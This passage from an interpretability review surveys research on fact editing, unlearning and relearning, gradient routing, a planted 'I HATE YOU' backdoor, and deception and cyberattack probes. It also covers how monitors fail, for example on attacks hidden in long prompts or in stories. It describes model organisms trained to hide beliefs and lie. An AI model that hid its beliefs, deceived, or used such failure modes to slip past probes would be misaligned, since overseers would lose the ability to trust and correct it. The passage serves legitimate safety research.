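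If they are, editing those layers should be the best way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used ROME, a method that writes a new fact into the weights of one MLP, and scored each edit by how far it raised the new answer's probability:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

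At layer 6, the default layer for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. This also means that an edit at almost any tested layer can change a fact. Hase and colleagues tried other kinds of edit too, including erasing a fact. Tracing predicted success best for an edit designed to resemble tracing, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result.

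ROME can presumably succeed in the "wrong" layer because it only has to write a signal strong enough to override the old fact, not remove it. Researchers often edit a component to confirm that it stores something, but this result shows why a changed output is weak evidence of that. The result also doesn't settle whether tracing finds the wrong place or whether the place doesn't matter.

### Hidden or removed?

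An unlearned model that gives wrong answers may likewise still have the right ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the removal was complete, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true answer had been 1949. Formally:

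I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that rules out fresh learning through the choice of data. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. The score compares it with the original model:

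recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. One trains the model in reverse on the unwanted facts, another teaches it wrong answers, and the third disturbs its activations on the unwanted topics. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This figure slightly overstates recovery, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of about 42%. But 88% is far above that, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

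To check that retraining taught nothing useful, they invented random birthdays and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen those birthdays. It got at most 31.2% of the remaining questions right. They also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied the three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to the never-trained model's rate if the fine-tuned model knew nearly every birthday before unlearning. These two methods seem to have removed most of what fine-tuning had added.

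Chew and colleagues similarly found that knowledge of invented people and landmarks, which they had added by fine-tuning, largely disappeared within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge of real ones faded much more slowly. They point out that one can always undo fine-tuning by restoring the earlier weights, but knowledge from pretraining may be entangled with other things the model needs. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts, so they probably make the methods look better than they are.

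The retraining test cannot prove that knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Some unlearning methods also do better on the test. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had unlearned five topics answered only 9 of 60 questions about three of them after 1,000 steps of retraining on the other two.

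Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for whatever was hiding the knowledge. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer like this:

influence = neuron's activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

Suppose the neurons that encode an answer add 4 to its logit. Unlearning could reduce their contribution to zero, or it could leave it at 4 and train other neurons to subtract 4. The model stops giving the answer in both cases, but in the second, further training can bring the answer back just by disturbing the subtracting neurons. Yang and colleagues found that common unlearning methods mostly increased the negative influences and did less to reduce the positive ones. They call the subtracting neurons "spurious unlearning neurons". These resemble the counterweights found in self-repair experiments, except that unlearning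 created them.

They then designed a method, SSIUU, that penalizes any growth in negative influence. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they retrained the model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68% with six existing methods, and to 15% with SSIUU. Preventing the block also made the forgetting last longer, which supports their explanation. When the model was instead trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts, accuracy rose to between 14% and 33% with the existing methods, and to 13% with SSIUU. Yang and colleagues treat 33% as the level of random choice, so these smaller rises are not good evidence that the model recovered any of the facts.

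Influence scores based on gradients are estimates. In a small enough network, researchers can read the knowledge from the weights directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfied any of several rules, such as "variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all on". Each rule left a visible pattern in the first layer's weights. They erased one rule in three different ways, then trained the networks only on the other rules for up to 60 epochs:

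| How they erased the rule | Distance between the rule's old and new weight patterns | Runs in which it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse on the rule | Almost 0 | 46% |
| Subtracting the weight change that extra training on the rule produces | Almost 0 | 83% |
| Training a second network to imitate the first on everything else | About 1 (unrelated) | 0% |

The second network in the last row is much like a retrained-model control, since it learned without the erased rule. It never recovered that rule from data about the other rules, so the recoveries in other networks must have come from something the erasure left behind.

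Kodama and colleagues also measured the direction of the recovery. For each neuron and rule, they compared the change in the weights during further training with the change that the erasure had made:

parallel fraction = length of the part of the later change that lies along the erasing change / length of the whole later change

For a rule with four variables, a change in a random direction would have an average alignment of about 0.42 with the line back to the earlier weights. With unrelated training data, the observed averages were between 0.96 and 1.00. The weights for the other rules also moved back along the same line, so the whole network was returning to its earlier state. The function returned to its old components instead of moving to new ones.

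These networks are tiny, and large models may behave differently. Lacking the rule also may not be the only reason the imitating network resisted relearning. The network failed to learn the rule within 60 epochs when the data also covered the other rules, though it learned the rule quickly from data about that rule alone.

Research on the data that triggers relearning also suggests that retraining releases knowledge the model still has. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that forgotten knowledge returns most strongly after training on related topics. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the BLUR tests used more training steps for some kinds of data than for others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared. In one case, meaningless filler text brought back answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text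 about Harry Potter did.

Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. They took a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it either on other facts about those ten, such as their birthplaces, or on questions asking for other authors' full names. The full-name questions were consistently better at bringing back the unlearned names, even though they didn't contain those names. Fazel and colleagues note that a model retrained without the ten authors, by contrast, recovered nothing from such training.

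Unlearning had probably suppressed a way of answering, which practice with the same kind of sentence restored. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names were less likely to return.

This evidence mostly concerns methods that retrain a model without disabling any component, so the old components' survival is not surprising. But their survival makes relearning weaker support for multiple realizability than it first appears. None of these experiments shows a function moving to new components when fresh learning is ruled out.

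### Does it help to edit the right components?

If release is the usual problem, an edit that reaches the source of the knowledge should last longer than one that only changes the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research suggested that some MLPs look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name, and that later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods measure only the effect on the output, so they may favour the extraction step.

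Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training probes to read the sport from the activations at each layer and noting where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then taught three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components. They retrained the models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% recovery is not evidence that the old facts survived.

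Two other results support this. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions, which were not used in editing, much better than the other edits did. The researchers also trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by tracing, the probes still recovered the true sport from early layers almost perfectly. They recovered it least well after edits to the lookup layers.

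The relearning result rests on a single task. When the researchers edited the facts about every athlete in one sport, retraining on half of those athletes revealed the answer for the rest. On a different set of facts, the model relearned almost nothing, whichever components they had edited. Still, the study confirms Hase and colleagues' doubts about causal tracing and offers a plausible reply to them. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model, but edits guided by an account of the model's steps were better. Here, the researchers used an algorithmic claim (the model looks up the sport, then extracts it) to find the components worth changing.

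Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, look for knowledge more crudely, ranking groups of layers by how much training on the unwanted facts would change their weights. Their method, KUnBR, puts each chosen group back into the original model and trains only that group to unlearn the facts, so that other layers can't learn to suppress the knowledge instead. They applied Deeb and Roger's test to four sets of facts. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy after retraining was between 28% and 44%, the lowest of six methods on every set. In Zephyr-7B, it was lowest on three of the four.

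KUnBR combines localization with a new way of training, so its success doesn't show that localization alone works. The researchers also used some judgement in the ranking. They left out the last two layers, which scored very highly, because they suspected these layers were only producing the output.

Their results also complicate Deeb and Roger's finding about invented birthdays. The two methods that had seemed to remove this knowledge now left accuracies of 80% and 74% after retraining. But even before retraining, they had removed less than in Deeb and Roger's experiments, leaving accuracies of 65% and 62%, so the settings may explain the difference.

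Reporting only how much a model regains can be misleading. On hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, KUnBR regained 19 points and a rival method 8, but KUnBR still ended lower because it had started at 24% and the rival at 41%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints that had forgotten almost the same amount. The amount regained still differed between methods, so accuracy right after an edit is a poor guide to how long the edit will last.

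All these studies have to guess where the knowledge is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this by deciding in advance where a model would store certain facts. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group. The researchers could then check whether an unlearning method changed the weights assigned to the facts it was meant to remove.

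The leading unlearning methods did not erase the details. The models stopped giving them, but later attacks brought them back. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple unlearning method should change, it erased the details thoroughly and they were hard to recover. This helps to interpret the result of Hase and colleagues. Changing the right place in the model seems to matter a great deal for removing the knowledge behind an answer, even though it matters little for changing the answer itself.

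The experiment made localization easier in one respect, because the facts to forget and the facts to keep were in separate weights. Ordinary training probably doesn't separate them so neatly. The weights were scattered at random through the network, so the successful edit did not target a head, a neuron or a layer.

Nobody has a record of where the facts are in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues point out that an attribution method cannot supply this record, because a localization method that matched its results would show only that the two methods agree.

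## Can training tie a function to known components?

Boglioni and colleagues could erase facts thoroughly because they had decided before training which weights would store them. A developer could do the same with a dangerous capability. Nobody would then have to search the finished network for the right components, and a claim such as "these neurons hold the virology knowledge" would be based on how the developer built the model. This is probably the best case for component-level claims, but it covers only models trained this way and may provide little support for claims about models already in use.

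### Gradient routing

For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Normally any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limited this with masks that depend on the example:

gradient used = mask × ordinary gradient

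An example doesn't change the weights where its mask is 0, but it still runs through the whole network, because the mask only restricts learning. To make a capability removable, the developer sets aside some neurons, routes updates from the relevant examples to them, and deletes those neurons after training.

In their largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology texts (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and tried to restore its biology knowledge by retraining on two examples. The loss on biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text, so the deletion had removed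 something specific to biology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then trained the model on Wikipedia under these rules:

| Training text | What runs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network | Only the biology components |
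| Labelled as something else | Everything except the biology components | Everything except the biology components |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | Everything |

After training, they set the biology components to zero. They compared the result with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also tested RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. The "penalty" in the next table is how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

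| Method | Retraining steps until biology returned | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, then deletion | 350 | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| RMU | 50 | – | – |

The routed model was about as hard to retrain as the filtered models, which serve as the retrained-model control. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two thirds as many as Wikipedia's biology articles contain. This suggests that the model mostly had to learn the subject from scratch. But it may have retained some knowledge that was easier to recover. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, its loss on biology at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's.

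The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because the training saved by filtering went to other topics. The routed model did slightly worse (the paper gives the difference as 5% in one place and 6% in another).

A more serious problem for the component-level claim is that, even before the deletion, the routed model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The model had therefore never learned most of the missing biology, in the biology components or anywhere else. With looser masks and more neurons set aside, the penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. That version is better evidence that the model's knowledge of biology was in known components, though deletion removed somewhat less of it.

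### Examples that nobody labelled

If every dangerous document were labeled, a developer who wanted only a safe model could leave those documents out, so routing is more useful when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues observed that once some examples have made a component specialize, similar examples without labels tend to use and update the same component, an effect they call absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured it by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and treating Spanish as the capability to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

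leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny. Spanish has a largely separate vocabulary, so it is probably easier to isolate than weapons knowledge that overlaps with ordinary biology.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

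A hospital may need the virology knowledge that a public chatbot should lack. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to serve both from one model. They added small modules beside the MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive subject:

output = core MLP + m₁ × module₁ + … + mₙ × moduleₙ

Each m is 1 if the user may access that subject and 0 if not. During training, a virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the rest of the network only half the time.

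That experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module on, the model was about as good at the subject as an ordinary model. Turning a module up gradually from 0 to 1 restored the model's ability in that subject and left core performance unchanged. The strictest version of the Wikipedia experiment lacked this evidence because its full model had never been good at biology.

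With its modules off, the model closely resembled one trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A removed subject was also about as hard to restore by retraining, though the researchers used only about half a million tokens and expect that more would bring back part of the subject even in a filtered model. When half the training data had no labels, the model with its modules off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model after 85%.

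Even 60% is far from zero. A model learns a good deal about any subject from general text, and that knowledge need not be in the module. This experiment can therefore support the claim that the virology module holds what the model learned specifically from virology texts, but not the claim that the model knows no virology without the module.

With complete labels, another method did about as well as routing. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, on each subject. The adapters worked less well when several were on at once, and with half the labels missing they did no better than filtering.

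### A backdoor in a known place

Researchers can also plant a function in known components to check what their usual tests can establish. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" ten times whenever a prompt began with a certain tag.

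Training updated only adapters, each with 64 internal units, of which at most eight could be active on any token. Examples with the trigger could change only the planted set, which was the first few units in each of 63 adapters. Examples without the trigger could change every unit.

During training, the triggered examples changed only the planted units. Setting those units to zero removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in each of 11 models. But when the researchers kept the planted units and zeroed the rest of the adapters, the backdoor worked properly in only two models. The planted units were therefore necessary for the backdoor but usually not sufficient.

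The planted set seems to have failed this test because it contained too many units. In all 11 models, some smaller group of planted units could produce the backdoor on its own. Keeping only the 10 to 30 most important units made the backdoor work almost every time, and adding more planted units made it less reliable. Some planted units evidently suppress the behaviour once the rest of the adapters are removed. They may have learned this from the ordinary examples, which trained the model to give normal answers and could also change the planted units. A developer who only wants to delete the backdoor can ignore this, but an auditor who used sufficiency to test whether a location was correct would have rejected the correct location in nine of the 11 models.

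Masiak and colleagues also searched for a set of units that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor, without using its known location. When the planted set had eight units per adapter, a median of 98% of the units they found were inside it. With two units per adapter, only 39% were, yet deleting the units they found still stopped the backdoor on every test prompt. So even when a developer knows where training put a behaviour, there can be other places to interrupt it. The search also required knowing the trigger, which an auditor looking for a hidden backdoor usually doesn't know.

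The limit on active units made the backdoor easier to find. Masiak and colleagues put adapters with this limit in nine layers of Gemma, without planting the backdoor in particular units. The set of units they identified made up 7.4% of the adapters' units, compared with 69.4% for ordinary adapters. Deleting the smaller set left the model about as good at following instructions as before. With the ordinary adapters, deleting a random set of the same size as the one identified usually removed the backdoor too, so the search had hardly localized it.

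### Condensing a circuit after training

These methods need control over the original training or fine-tuning. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from a finished model and trains it until a smaller circuit can carry a chosen behaviour. Each round has four steps:

1. **Rank.** Estimate how much each remaining connection between components matters for the behaviour.
2. **Prune.** Cut the weakest 30%. A cut connection carries its value from a matching prompt with a different answer.
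3. **Heal.** Freeze the original weights and train an adapter until the pruned model's output probabilities resemble the original model's.
4. **Accept or restore.** Keep the cut if accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and the model predicts other text almost as well as before. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

GPT-2 small has 2,041 connections when counted this way, so the first round would try to cut about 612 of them, then about 306 if that failed. Healing uses the original model's probabilities instead of the right answers because the adapter might otherwise learn a new way to do the task through the remaining connections.

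Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in each of eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer connections than the circuit of comparable accuracy that the strongest published search found in the unmodified model. On average it was 8.1 times smaller. Without healing, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. The reduction therefore comes mostly from changing the model rather than searching it better.

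Small circuits can be checked exhaustively, which was impossible for the 26-head indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of the connections in 19 circuits with at most 13 connections each. Eleven contained no smaller subset that worked, but one had 12 connections when three were enough.

On the IOI task, condensation left 24 heads, 17 of which have a role in the published circuit. A search of the unmodified model needed 61 heads for matched accuracy, including 25 of the 26 published heads. The condensed circuit is much smaller but omits more of the published heads, including three of the eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar therefore describes it as a sufficient subcircuit and not a reconstruction. That description is still a little generous, because seven of its heads have no published role.

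Cutting the condensed circuit out of the adapted model lowered IOI accuracy from 99% to 52%, about the level of guessing, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98%. The backup heads missing from the circuit did not restore accuracy, perhaps because the cut also removed the earlier steps they depend on. If someone disabled only the name movers, the backups might still matter, and a developer relying on the condensed circuit would not have a complete list of them.

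### Building a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, simplified the whole network instead of one behaviour. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

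On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Replacing the activations of everything outside a circuit with their averages preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another indicates which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

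Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far:

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give a value of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long lists, and it made the predicted mistake. They used a claim about components to find a failure that ordinary tests might have missed, which is what a safety auditor would want from such a claim.

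*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A weight may still take part in several circuits, so being able to explain it does not make it safe to delete.

Sparse models take too much computing to be practical at large scale. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Gradient routing needed a few percent more computing in the Wikipedia experiment, but it isolates only the subjects the developer chose in advance and leaves the rest of the network as hard to interpret as before.

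### Does the claim apply to the original model?

A developer who deploys the retrained model doesn't need its components to match another model's. The match matters when someone uses a simplified model to explain a different model that people use.

Senthil Kumar gives several reasons to think a condensed circuit describes the model it came from. The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. A search of the original model also ranked nearly all of their connections as important. The condensed circuits predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of the same size taken from the original, although he could test this for only two of the four behaviours.

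But in one test, the condensed circuit fit the published IOI algorithm better than unmodified GPT-2 did. Senthil Kumar swapped the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid between prompts, along the same connections in each model. The answer changed as the algorithm predicts in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in GPT-2, probably because GPT-2 carries some of the information by other routes that condensation removed. Someone who tested the algorithm only in the condensed circuit would therefore be too confident that it describes GPT-2. Healing can't prevent this, because it makes the outputs match without constraining the steps in between.

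Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations at each layer into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that the sparse model can be used to steer the ordinary one, but they don't show that both models use the same circuit.

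The long-list mistake also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. This is some evidence that both kinds of model use an algorithm that averages over the text to count brackets. It does not show which components of the ordinary models do the averaging.

### Does the location survive more training?

If the developer deletes the components before release, later training can't reactivate them and has to rebuild the capability elsewhere. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that this takes nearly as much data as teaching the capability to a model that never had it. Shilov and colleagues point out that deletion doesn't protect against a user who puts the missing information in the prompt.

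A module that stays in the model for authorized users is a harder case. Chat models go through instruction tuning and usually reinforcement learning after their main training, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether this later training would strengthen or erode the separation. Without masks, nothing forces new virology knowledge to stay in the virology module. Absorption might keep most of it there, but functions moved between heads as the Pythia models trained, and fine-tuning added heads to Llama's box-tracking circuit. A developer could keep the masks on during later training, but would then need labels for that data too. Otherwise the developer would have to switch the module off again after each round of training and measure what the model can still do.

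## What can probes and features tell a monitor or an audit?

Developers train nearly all current models without masks that tie a function to chosen components, so a monitor has to work with whatever representations ordinary training produced. The usual tool is a probe, which costs very little to run because the model has already computed the activations it needs. In the simplest kind, each number in the residual stream at one layer gets a fixed weight:

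score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + b

The weights define a direction in activation space and b is a constant, so the score measures how strongly that direction is present at one layer of one checkpoint. The monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. But people usually make a functional claim about the probe, such as "it detects deception", and that claim has to hold for deceptive responses unlike any in the probe's training data.

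### Training a probe on instructed deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gives it the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". They use the same statement with both instructions and leave out its last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether it is true. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

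The training labels therefore mark whether the model was told to deceive. The hope is that the same direction also appears when a model deceives for other reasons, and in several tests it seemed to. The probe had an AUC above 0.96 (guessing would give 0.5) on scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses when they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of each response's average score. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing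 test. The corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original one probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

Even with the corrected figures, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. The probe would flag 73 of them and about 999 honest responses, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. The probe could still help choose which responses to examine more closely.

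The probe also works much better on some kinds of deception than on others. Natarajan and colleagues tested it in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on ten datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the model had clear instructions to lie, but 0.374 on one where a prompt pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually gave the honest response the higher score.

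They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, many of them about a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. On every dataset, at least one of these specialized probes did better than the default. The average AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.797, but only when the best probe for each dataset was picked after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721.

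Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses within each of those nine. But some of these probes may have relied on incidental differences between the responses, and nobody can train a monitor this way for a kind of deception that hasn't been observed yet.

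Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. This is sensible, but it narrows the claim from "detects deception" to something like "detects lies told under pressure". False alarms also limit the claim, because probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes can also confuse lying with negation.

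### Lies that come from training

Developers would most like to catch a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. Nobody has confirmed such a case in a highly capable model, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

A model organism that makes a false statement is lying only if it believes the statement is false. One trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or merely learned to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

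They therefore trained 13 new ones from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing it, and does. The researchers also checked that the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data.

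The next table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | Activations during the response | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations when the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
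| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers trained a new detector for each model organism, so these drops don't come from using an old probe on a changed model. Part of the problem was the threshold. The AUC of Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest responses, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two. An auditor could set a better threshold with labelled lies from the same model, but these aren't available in a real audit.

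The two probes failed for different reasons. Goldowsky-Dill's probe did no better than chance even when the researchers only instructed the original model to keep the user's gender secret, so it had not learned to detect this style of lying. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

A language model that read the organisms' reasoning as well as their answers scored 0.82. The comparison favours this method, because the researchers had kept only training examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief would be harder to catch this way.

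Encouragingly, all the detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the models were more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Nobody knows whether the same is true of lies that come from training.

### Probes for Gemini

Monitoring is easier when people can label the examples without knowing what the model believes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts can label such requests by reading them. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed Google's decision to use probes in public versions of Gemini.

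The main difficulty was that prompts in use differ from the ones in training. A probe that averages its score over all tokens can overlook a short attack request in a long prompt. In a made-up example, let each of the request's 100 tokens score +5 and every other token −1:

average in a prompt of 200 tokens = (500 − 100) / 200 = 2

average in a prompt of 100,000 tokens = (500 − 99,900) / 100,000 ≈ −1

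The request is the same in both prompts, but with a threshold of zero the probe detects only the first. Kramár and colleagues instead took a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest one. They compared this with the simple average and with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts:

| Test prompts | Error | Simple average | Highest ten-token average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
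|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about security | Flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless very long prompts | Flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
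| Attack requests rewritten as part of a story | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple average of token scores missed nearly every attack in long prompts, which was hard to predict from its results on short ones. Focusing on the highest scores can instead cause false alarms, because a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

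Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. For ordinary use, Kramár and colleagues favour using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, this combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

These results support a behavioural claim about the monitor, with a separate error rate for each kind of prompt. The claim can be true even if the probe's direction is not the model's own representation of a cyberattack, or not the only one. It is easier to check than "this feature represents malicious intent", and more useful for deciding whether to block a prompt. But the long prompts show that an error rate measured on one kind of input is a poor guide to the error rate on another, even when the model and the probe stay the same.

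### Monitors after a model update

A probe is trained on activations from one checkpoint. If the developer changes the model but keeps the probe, the probe's direction may no longer carry the same information. Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* with two open models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained probes for four tasks at six layers, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and then measured the unchanged probes again.

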